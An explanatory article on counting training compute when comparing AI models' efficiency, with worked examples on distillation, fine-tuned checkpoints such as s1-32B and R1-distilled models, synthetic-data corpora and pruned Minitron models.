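# Counting teacher-model, pretraining and data compute when comparing AI training efficiency

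## What does a fixed-score comparison measure, and what does it leave out?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers treat it as a rough measure of how much work went into the model. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also gives the usual definition of efficiency, under which one model is more efficient than another if it performs equally well but takes less compute to train or run.

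Small models now reach scores that once took far larger training runs, so they look extremely efficient by this definition. But many of them relied on other models. Some learned from the outputs of a larger model, some started from a model that was already trained, and some learned from text that another model wrote or selected. Most comparisons count only the compute for the last training run and leave out the compute those other models required.

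### Counting the operations

For a language model, two numbers give a decent estimate of training compute. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values (or weights) that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that the model trains on. Passing one token forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, so four more. That makes six:

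training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, set out this arithmetic in an appendix, and researchers still use it. For example, the main model in *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training with synthetic text, has 594 million parameters and trained on 264 tokens per parameter, or about 157 billion tokens. Six times 594 million times 157 billion is roughly 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs.

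The rule is approximate and leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted compute more fully for two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and got totals 12% and 13% higher than the rule gives. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the rule also has to be adjusted to count only the active parameters. One such model in *It's All Training* has 13.2 billion parameters but uses 1.05 billion per token, so using the larger number overstates its compute more than twelvefold.

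Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by making attempts and getting them scored, takes more compute per token because the model has to generate the attempts first. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one forward pass to generate the attempts and another for a reference model that computes how likely each attempt was. If the two models are the same size, the total is about ten operations per parameter per token instead of six.

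Developers often publish neither parameter counts nor token counts. In that case, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a research group's database of AI models, estimates compute from hardware. It multiplies chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed that real runs achieve (typically 30–50%). Even for estimates it rates as confident, Epoch AI allows a factor of three either way, a much wider margin than 12%.

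### The AlexNet comparison

A fixed-score comparison measures how much training compute different models needed to reach the same benchmark score. The first well-known one was OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). It used the score of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. The target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, meaning that the right label was among the network's five best guesses 79.1% of the time.

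Hernandez and Brown took open-source versions of later networks, trained them from scratch on the same 1.28 million images, and noted how many passes through the images each one needed to match AlexNet. (For EfficientNet, the 2019 winner, they got the figures from its developers.) Operations per image, times images per pass, times passes, gave the compute. OpenAI published the record-holders in teraflop/s-days, a unit equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP:

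| Network | Year | Compute to match AlexNet (teraflop/s-days) | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3.1 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 0.71 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 0.28 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 0.15 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 0.12 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 0.069 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

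To reach the same score, AlexNet needed 90 passes over the training data and EfficientNet-b0 needed four, each using about half as much compute. The compute required therefore fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

The 44-fold gain depends partly on how the comparison is set up. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown note that if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. They also smoothed the schedule on which the newer networks' learning rate falls during training, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The gain also varies by task. For English-to-French translation, they found a 61-fold reduction in compute in only three years.

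Hernandez and Brown say explicitly that they count the final training run of a finished design and leave out development. This makes EfficientNet in particular look more efficient, because its design came partly from an architecture search, an automated trial of many candidate networks, and the 0.069 figure excludes the search's compute. But EfficientNet took only a design from the search. All its training on photographs took place in the counted run, without pretrained weights or answers from another model. Few comparisons since have been as free of outside inputs, even in image recognition, where later networks often used extra images or a teacher model.

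### Upstream compute

Final-run compute covers only the training of the model being compared. Upstream compute is the compute that went into any other models or data the result depends on.

Distillation is the clearest case. A small model, the student, trains on the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher, or on text or labels that the teacher produces. Training the teacher takes six operations per parameter per token, and running it to produce the student's targets takes two. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) counts the two separately. This is useful because the teacher may already exist, or may be worth training for use as a product, whereas the developer has to run it again for each new student unless they have stored its outputs.

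Upstream compute also includes pretraining. Many developers start from a checkpoint, the saved weights of a model that has already had a long general training run, and add a short run of their own. Counting only the short run leaves out the compute used to produce the checkpoint.

Preparing training data also uses compute when models write synthetic text, label examples or filter large collections, because each task takes at least a forward pass over whatever they write or read. Discarded output takes as much compute to generate as output that is kept. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) give the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to select the ten. The generator may also need training. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for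 Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), training and running a one-billion-parameter generator took 26.7% of the total chip-hours for a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, where pretraining took a larger share.

A single model can depend on several of these earlier uses of compute. The 594-million-parameter model from the worked example was trained entirely on SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that other models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. To make the corpus, the SYNTH team fine-tuned helper models on the outputs of a frontier language model, then ran the helpers over the source passages many times. One helper started from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. *It's All Training* reports that its models score within 0.7 points of Qwen3-0.6B on open-ended tasks, though Qwen3-0.6B is of similar size and was trained on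 many times more tokens. The figure of 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP excludes all the compute used for Gemma, the frontier model, the helpers and writing the corpus.

The work people do to make data has no FLOP figure, whether they are experts writing model answers, annotators labeling images, or contractors building practice tasks. According to a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, one supplier, Surge AI, has over $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. If a developer pays chemists for ten thousand worked answers, no compute count goes up, but it does if a model writes the same answers, at least under rules that include upstream compute. Human-made data therefore needs a separate entry, in money or hours.

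### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Researchers use fixed-score comparisons to estimate algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The term is slightly misleading because better data also contributes, and some researchers prefer "software progress". *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times less compute each year. Some of that spread is noise, and some arises because the estimates measure two different things.

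Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls when developers can learn from existing models. It is fairly easy to observe by collecting models' release dates, scores and compute estimates, then drawing a line for each score through the models that reached it with the least compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, depending on how one averages the lines.

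Frontier progress is how much better algorithms and data raise the best capability reachable with a given compute budget. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on a training run that never happened. Hernandez and Brown faced this problem when they defined "effective compute" as the compute that the methods of 2012, simply scaled up, would have needed to match the systems of 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain to get a 7.5-million-fold increase, which they labelled more speculative than the rest of their paper. More recently, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated statistically how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, then attributed the remaining rise among frontier models to better recipes. Their central estimate is about 6 times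 a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

Upstream compute affects catch-up and frontier progress differently. A developer who is catching up can learn from a model that already has the capability in question. A developer at the frontier has no such model but can still use older models to write or filter data. The AlexNet result measures catch-up, since AlexNet had already set the score, but the later networks did not use AlexNet's weights or outputs.

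### Five ways to handle it

Anyone who compares training efficiency has to do something about upstream compute, even if only by default. There are five options in use or under discussion:

- Ignore it: count the final run and nothing else.
- Count only the added cost: include the compute for using the teacher or generator, and treat its training as already paid for.
- Amortise it: divide each upstream cost among all the models or uses that benefit.
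- Count it in full: charge the whole upstream bill to the one model under comparison.
- Drop the affected models: leave them out of the data, as Ho and colleagues did with distilled models in their main estimate.

The choice of how to count upstream compute can change a result substantially, as the SYNTH model shows. As a rough estimate, if a 12-billion-parameter model wrote all 80 billion tokens of the corpus, at two operations per parameter per token, the writing took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than three times the compute of the final run. Without upstream compute, the model's total is 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Including the writing raises it to about 2.5 × 10²¹. The SYNTH team trained four models on the corpus, and splitting the writing compute equally among them gives a total of about 1.0 × 10²¹ for this one. A full count would add the training of Gemma 3 12B and of a frontier model that the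 paper does not name, so that total is unknown. The last option removes the model from the chart.

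## What does a distilled model cost once its teacher is counted?

A language model normally learns by predicting the next token of a text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

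In distillation, the teacher processes the same text as the student, and its probabilities for all possible next tokens replace the single correct token as the student's training target. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from BERT, a Google language model that predicts hidden words instead of next ones. To complete a sentence about "the beginning of a beautiful" something, BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to "future", "story", "world" and many others. The original text contains only one of these words, so ordinary training would treat the rest as wrong. A student trained on BERT's probabilities learns from this one sentence roughly how plausible each word is.

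The student's loss at each position is then:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability for a token) × log(student's probability for that token)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers can mix in some of the ordinary loss, or flatten both sets of probabilities with a "temperature" setting so that unlikely tokens carry more weight. Researchers still disagree about why distillation works. Some think the useful information is in how the teacher ranks the wrong answers, while others think the teacher's probabilities are a less noisy target than single tokens.

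When the student instead trains on text that the teacher wrote, a form of synthetic data, it uses the ordinary loss.

### Adding up the compute

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study led by researchers at Apple, gives a formula for the total. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each forward pass, it becomes:

total ≈ 6 × Nₛ × Dₛ + a × 2 × Nₜ × Dₛ + b × 6 × Nₜ × Dₜ

Nₛ and Nₜ are the student's and teacher's parameters, Dₛ is the number of tokens the student trains on, and Dₜ is the number the teacher trained on. The three terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. The letters a and b are switches, which are 1 if the comparison includes that cost and 0 if it doesn't. They can also take values in between, so setting b to 1/20 divides the teacher's training among 20 students. (The Apple team used a more exact count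 for its own results, because attention takes a noticeable share of the compute in small models that read long passages.)

Take a student with 1 billion parameters that trains on 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 10 billion parameters that trained on 1 trillion. Training the student takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Running the teacher over the student's tokens adds 2 × 10²¹, and training the teacher adds 6 × 10²². The paper names four scenarios, one for each setting of the switches:

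| Scenario | Counts running the teacher? | Counts training the teacher? | Total (FLOP) | Total if 20 students share the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | No | No | 6 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Teacher inference | Yes | No | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| Teacher pretraining | No | Yes | 6.06 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| Teacher pretraining + inference | Yes | Yes | 6.26 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²¹ |

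The compute for the same student therefore ranges from 6 × 10²⁰ to 6.26 × 10²² FLOP, a 104-fold difference, depending on what is counted. Dividing the teacher's training compute among 20 students narrows the difference to about ninefold. With 100 students, each one's share of the teacher's training compute would equal the compute used to train the student itself.

The "teacher inference" scenario fits a teacher that already exists or has other uses. The "teacher pretraining" scenario fits a developer who has to train the teacher but stores its outputs and reuses them for many students, so running the teacher adds almost no compute per student. The total of 6.06 × 10²² is slightly odd because it spreads the compute for running the teacher over many students but assigns all the compute for training it to one. If 20 students shared the compute for both training and running the teacher, each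 student's total would be about 3.7 × 10²¹.

Storing the teacher's outputs also takes a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the full outputs for 100 billion tokens would fill 6.4 petabytes. Keeping only the few most likely tokens at each position makes this manageable, and the Apple team tested how well students learn from these shortened lists.

Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size. In the example the teacher is ten times as large, so leaving out its forward passes understates the total compute by a factor of more than four.

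Some researchers do count those passes. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) defines the compute for distillation as teacher inference plus student training, and reports that teacher inference accounts for most of it. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, trained small models to work out what a name refers to, such as whether "Mercury" means the planet, the element or the singer. They count the compute for training the student, running the teacher, and generating the student's text during training. Neither paper counts the compute used to train the teacher, so both follow the "teacher inference" scenario.

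### When does distillation save compute?

The formula also gives the size of the ordinary training run that a distilled model should be compared with. Distilling the 1-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens takes 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train it in the ordinary way on about 430 billion tokens. If the developer also has to train the teacher, the total compute would cover ordinary training of the student on about 10 trillion tokens.

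The Apple team trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens to find out which option gives the better model. One set of runs used six teachers and varied the students' size and training length. Another kept four students fixed and varied the teachers, and a third paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. The team fitted an equation that predicts a student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's loss. Its predictions came within about 1% of the measured losses, even for models stronger than those used to fit it.

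The teacher's size and training length affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should produce equally good students if their losses match. But the small teacher takes less compute to run, and the two may have taken very different amounts to train, so equally good students of the same size can have very different upstream compute.

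Even when the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation helps only up to a point. With a modest number of tokens, the student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from the text alone. With enough tokens, ordinary training catches up, and it overtakes distillation unless the teacher suits the student almost perfectly. Ordinary training needs more compute to catch up when the student is larger.

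When the teacher's training is counted toward a single student's compute, ordinary training gives a lower loss than distillation at every budget the team considered. They say this is to be expected, because otherwise training a second model first would beat training directly on the data. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the student's training stays below the crossover for its size and the teacher already exists or has other uses.

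In the worked example, a developer who starts with nothing and has 6.26 × 10²² FLOP to spend should skip the teacher and train the small model directly. This conclusion assumes, as the compute formula does, that the developer can find 10 trillion tokens of good text. It also relies on extrapolation. The team used the fitted equation to work out how best to divide budgets as large as 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 200 times the compute of any of their training runs.

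Those calculations also show that the best choice of teacher depends on whether the developer's compute budget has to cover it. If the budget must cover both training and running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. Beyond that size, each forward pass uses too much compute, and the developer does better to train the teacher for longer than to make it larger. For students of up to about 3 billion parameters, most of a small budget (around 10²¹ FLOP) should go to training the teacher. With a very large budget, the developer should split most of it evenly between training the student and running the teacher. A teacher ten times the student's size, as in the worked example, makes sense mainly for a developer who treats the compute for training the teacher as already spent.

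### A better teacher can produce a worse student

Using more compute to train the teacher doesn't always improve the student. In the Apple team's experiments, better teachers produced better students up to a point, and worse ones after that. Researchers had seen this effect, called the capacity gap, many times before and usually attributed it to the difference in size between the two models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* attributes it to a difference in learning ability, which depends on how much training each model gets as well as on its size.

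The paper proves that the effect occurs in a simple mathematical setting. A teacher approximates a target by adding up m components, and a student copies the teacher using only the first n components. Both have a limit on the total size of their coefficients. While m is smaller than n, each extra component makes the teacher more accurate, and the student can copy the improvement. Once m exceeds n, the teacher has to use some of its limited coefficient total on components the student lacks, which leaves less for the ones they share. The student's error then stays level or rises while the teacher's keeps falling.

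The team found the same pattern in small neural networks that learned a puzzle with easy and hard cases. For a student of a given width, widening the teacher improved the student at first and then made it worse. Training one wide teacher on more and more data, without changing its size, had a similar effect.

The capacity gap makes full counting harder to interpret. Suppose a developer doubles the teacher's training and the student comes out slightly worse. In the worked example, a full count would nearly double the student's compute, although the extra compute did not improve its score. The total accurately measures the compute used, but it is a poor guide to how much the student benefited.

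### How far do these results carry?

The Apple team trained every model on the English part of the C4 web-text collection and had to repeat some of it in the longest runs. They measured success mainly by loss. Scores on standard English-language tests followed the loss closely, but C4 is poor training material for reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about performance on the mathematics and coding tests that many recent comparisons use.

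*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) predicts how distillation with a fixed teacher changes a model's loss on different kinds of task. In its main tests, question answering improved while mathematics and code barely changed. When the training data was heavily reused, or the model was tested on other sets of questions, the effect on question answering reversed. Different abilities may therefore have different crossover points, which a single crossover point for "performance" would not show.

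The students also learned only from the teacher's full probabilities. The Apple team expects its broader findings to hold for students that learn from text the teacher wrote, but did not test this. This matters because developers who can use a model only through its public interface can usually collect its text but not its full probabilities. The team also notes a conflict with earlier research on image recognition, which found that distillation works best over very long training runs.

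### DistilBERT and the 3% figure

BERT was expensive to run, so a year after its release Sanh and colleagues at the company Hugging Face distilled a smaller version, DistilBERT, which Quanta Magazine says came into wide use in business and research. They removed half of the layers from BERT-base, the smaller of Google's two main versions, which cut it from 110 million parameters to 66 million. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, against 79.5 for BERT-base, so it kept 97% of the score with 40% fewer parameters.

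Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that DistilBERT took only 3% of the compute used to train the original BERT, and infers that distillation cut training compute thirty- to fortyfold. The DistilBERT paper doesn't support this, because Sanh and colleagues don't compare the two models' compute. They report training DistilBERT on eight V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. For comparison, they mention that RoBERTa, a later model that applied much more training to BERT's design, took a day on 1,024 V100s, or 24,576 chip-hours. The 3% probably comes from this comparison, since 720 is 2.9% of 24,576.

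The true share of BERT's compute was much larger. The *ELECTRA* paper (2020) puts BERT-base at 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the shorter of two RoBERTa runs at 6.4 × 10²⁰. If Sanh and colleagues meant the shorter run, 2.9% of its compute is about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 29% of BERT-base's.

Chip speed gives another estimate. The ELECTRA paper reports that training a small BERT for four days on a single V100 took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the same rate, DistilBERT's 720 chip-hours come to about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 16% of BERT-base's compute. Both estimates are rough, since the same chip runs at different speeds with different models and software, but they suggest that DistilBERT took roughly a sixth to a third of BERT-base's compute.

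That still leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, BERT-base. Including it brings the total to between 7.4 and 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 16–29% more than BERT-base alone. Under a full count, any distilled model takes more compute than its teacher, because the total includes the teacher's training.

DistilBERT's result depended on BERT's training through its starting weights as well as through BERT's predictions. Sanh and colleagues built the starting weights by copying every other layer of BERT. Starting from random weights instead lowered the GLUE score by 3.7 points. Removing the loss that compares DistilBERT's predictions with BERT's lowered it by about 3.0 points.

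In 2020, the ELECTRA team counted the teacher's compute, arguing that distilled models can score well but first require "substantial compute to pre-train the larger teacher model". Their results list TinyBERT and MobileBERT, two models distilled from BERT, at "6.4e19+" FLOP. The number is BERT-base's training compute, and the plus sign stands for whatever distillation added. Distillation looks much less impressive when the teacher is counted. TinyBERT averaged 80.6 on the GLUE test set, while a model of about the same size that the team trained from scratch averaged 79.7 and took 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about half of TinyBERT's minimum.

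This agrees with the Apple team's finding that ordinary training does better when all of the teacher's compute is counted against one student. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the ELECTRA model also used a more efficient training method and more data. A team promoting models trained from scratch also had a clear interest in counting the teacher. Still, the plus sign was an honest way to report compute that they couldn't fully know.

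### A recent paper that says what it excludes

Newer distillation methods have more stages, so a compute figure can leave out more. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answer to a problem, and the teacher computes a probability for each token in it. Training makes the student more likely to choose tokens that the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did, and less likely to choose tokens that the teacher gave a lower one. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes, which might never appear in text the teacher wrote.

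A teacher can be good at solving problems from the beginning but worse at continuing a student's half-finished attempt. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* by retraining the teacher first. They cut off student solutions partway through, have the teacher finish them, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. They then distill from the retrained teacher, which also takes over from the student at certain points to write short stretches of the solution.

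Ma and colleagues tested their method with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. It averaged 47.65% on eight mathematics benchmarks after 16.42 GPU-hours, while the best competing method, Relay-OPD, averaged 45.35% after 18.75 GPU-hours. They describe this as 2.3 points more accuracy with 12.4% less student training compute.

According to an appendix, the 16.42 hours for the student exclude both retraining the teacher and generating the partial solutions used in that retraining. The teacher's retraining ran for 128 steps, with 32 partial solutions per step and eight attempts at each, for 32,768 attempts in all. The student reached its best result after 36 steps of 128 problems, or 4,608 solutions. The paper doesn't give the length of the teacher's attempts. If they were about as long as the student's solutions, retraining the teacher took roughly ten times as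 many operations as the part that the 16.42 hours cover.

In the main comparison, Relay-OPD also had a retrained teacher, whose retraining ran for the same number of steps and consisted of solving problems from the beginning. Leaving out the retraining therefore treats the two methods alike, and the comparison is a reasonable test of which kind of retraining helps the student more. It is weaker evidence about which method uses less compute overall. Relay-OPD scored 45.33% with the original teacher, almost exactly what it scored with the retrained one. A developer could get to about 45% without retraining the teacher, whereas the new method needs that stage to reach 47.65%. When all the compute is counted, the new method probably uses several times more than Relay-OPD with the original teacher, rather than 12.4% less, to gain the extra 2.3 points.

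How much compute the retrained teacher adds per student depends on how many students use it. Ma and colleagues reused theirs, unchanged, for a student with 0.6 billion parameters. That student averaged 30.80%, compared with 29.64% for Relay-OPD, even though the teacher was retrained only on the larger student's attempts.

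## How much of a fine-tuned model's result was paid for by its starting checkpoint?

DistilBERT took its starting weights from BERT. Many developers now inherit much more than that, because they fine-tune checkpoints that another company trained on trillions of tokens. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples.)

### What a checkpoint is worth in data

One way to measure a checkpoint's contribution is to estimate how much extra training data it replaces. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict Python code, starting some from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ordinary text. They estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would need, starting from random weights, to reach the pretrained model's loss, and called this amount the "effective data transferred". In their main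 example, a 40-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on only 300,000 characters of Python, and the effective data transferred was roughly a thousand times that amount.

When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (parameters)^β

For models pretrained on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38, with data measured in characters. In the example, the formula gives about 140 million characters of transferred data, or 470 times the fine-tuning data, which is off by about a factor of two. Because α is small, doubling the Python fine-tuning data raises the amount transferred by only 13%, and the relative contribution of pretraining shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows. When half of the pretraining data was code in other languages, k was 11 times higher.

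When Python data was plentiful, small pretrained models ended up worse than small models trained from scratch, as if pretraining had fixed their weights in a way that further training couldn't undo. Hernandez and colleagues also found that fine-tuning was more efficient in compute when data was scarce. They labelled that result "ignoring pre-training", and considered it reasonable to leave out the pretraining compute when the model already exists.

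Their formula has no term for the amount of pretraining, so it can't show how much additional pretraining compute improves the result. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) added that term and found that fine-tuning data lowers the loss more effectively after longer pretraining, though the trade-off differed a lot between datasets. For image tasks, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining data affected performance most, followed by model size, while the amount of fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect. If that holds generally, counting only the final run's compute leaves out the input that affects performance most.

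### s1-32B: 26 minutes of training

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when software added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue and use more compute to answer.

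s1-32B's final run made five passes through a training set of 4.7 million tokens, for a total of 23.5 million. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for that. An estimate from the chips, assuming they ran at 30–50% of their peak speed, gives 0.7 to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. By either method, the run took about as much compute as DistilBERT's or less.

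The checkpoint took vastly more. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the pretraining data came to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model went through all of it once, pretraining took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 770,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. Alibaba's own fine-tuning hardly changes this. It used a little over a million examples, twice each, and even if every example had filled the 32,768-token limit, that would add less than half a percent. (The report also describes reinforcement learning, which would add more.)

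Gemini's contribution is harder to estimate because Google hasn't published the model's size. The team had Gemini answer 59,029 questions before choosing 1,000 of them. Its reasoning averaged 3,600 tokens per question, or about 210 million tokens in total. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them took more compute than fine-tuning s1-32B if Gemini uses more than about 11 billion parameters per token. Counting only the 1,000 answers the team kept would raise that threshold to about 480 billion.

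The discarded answers should be counted because selection improved the result. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random from the same pool gave only 36.7% on AIME. Selection also took compute, because two Qwen models attempted roughly 51,000 of the questions so that the team could remove any that either model got right. If those attempts averaged 1,100 tokens, they took as much compute as the fine-tuning.

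Even so, running Gemini and the filters almost certainly took a tiny fraction of the compute used to pretrain Qwen. Only the compute used to train Gemini itself could be comparable, and that figure isn't public.

The checkpoint accounts for nearly all of the compute that can be estimated behind the 50% score, and it could already score 26.7% alone, a little over half as much. Neither comparison can divide the credit between the checkpoint and the fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning depends on what the checkpoint had already learned. Its 4.7 million tokens are far too little text to teach a network with random weights to read the questions. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already learned to reason during pretraining, and that their fine-tuning "just activates it".

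The teacher still made a difference. A week after releasing s1, the team replaced Gemini's answers with ones from DeepSeek's R1 model, keeping the same 1,000 questions and training procedure. With neither model using the "Wait" trick, the score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2025 competition. Each set has 30 problems, so the first gain is only two problems, but the second is seven. If fine-tuning only switched on an ability the model already had, the choice of teacher probably shouldn't matter that much.

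### The R1-distilled models

DeepSeek used R1 in the same way on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six smaller models that started from Qwen and Llama checkpoints with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained each one for two or three passes over 800,000 examples. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, three passes would take at most 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, even if every example filled the 32,768-token limit. Pretraining the checkpoint therefore took at least 230 times as much compute as the distillation run.

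DeepSeek also reported that the teacher took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Most of this, 101,000 hours, went into R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning. R1 itself took 41,000 hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. Split evenly among the six students, the total is 24,500 chip-hours each.

But R1 is also a fine-tuned model. The $294,000 covers only training that started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. It excludes the cost of that checkpoint, which is disputed, and of preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. A full count for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would therefore include two large pretraining runs, Alibaba's and DeepSeek's.

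### Pruned models

A developer who wants a model smaller than the available checkpoint can prune the checkpoint. Structured pruning removes whole layers or makes them narrower. Sparse pruning keeps the network's shape but sets individual weights to zero. Both methods usually damage the model, so the developer then retrains it.

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, pruned Nvidia's Nemotron-4 15B to 8 billion parameters, then pruned the result to 4 billion. They retrained both models, called Minitron, by distillation on 94 billion tokens. Their headline claim is that each additional model needs up to 40 times fewer training tokens. That figure compares Minitron 8B with Nemotron-3 8B, an older model that Nvidia trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens. It doesn't include the 8 trillion tokens used to train the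 15-billion-parameter parent.

Muralidharan and colleagues also calculate the compute saved when the parent's training is included. One training step takes 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the 15-billion-parameter model, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for the 8-billion one and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the 4-billion one. Training all three from scratch for the same number of steps would take 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP times that number. Pruning divides the two smaller figures by 40, which lowers the total to 4.5 × 10¹⁷ and so cuts the compute for the whole family by a factor of 1.8. Their calculation leaves out the compute for running the teacher, but adding it doesn't change the rounded result.

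Even the 1.8-fold saving may be too high, because it assumes that Nvidia would have trained the smaller models for as long as the largest. If it had trained them on 3.8 trillion tokens, the figure behind the 40-fold claim, the saving would be about 1.4-fold. But Minitron 8B beat Nemotron-3 8B by 63.8% to 54.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so training a model from scratch to match it might well take more than 3.8 trillion tokens.

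Under the same assumption of equal training, a developer who wants only the 8-billion-parameter model and has no parent to start from would use 1.8 times as much compute by training a parent, pruning it and retraining the result as by training the smaller model directly. For the 4-billion-parameter model alone, producing both larger models first brings the total to 3.7 times the compute of training it directly.

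Those figures count compute but don't test whether direct training would give an equally good model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested this with models based on the design of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a parent on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of its parameters and retrained the result on another 50 billion. They compared it with models of the pruned shape trained from scratch, either on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. These are some of the average scores on eight language tests:

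| Pruning method | What it removes | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | Layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron width | Channels | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Layers, channels and attention heads | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| FLAP | Channels and attention heads | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Wanda (unstructured) | Individual weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

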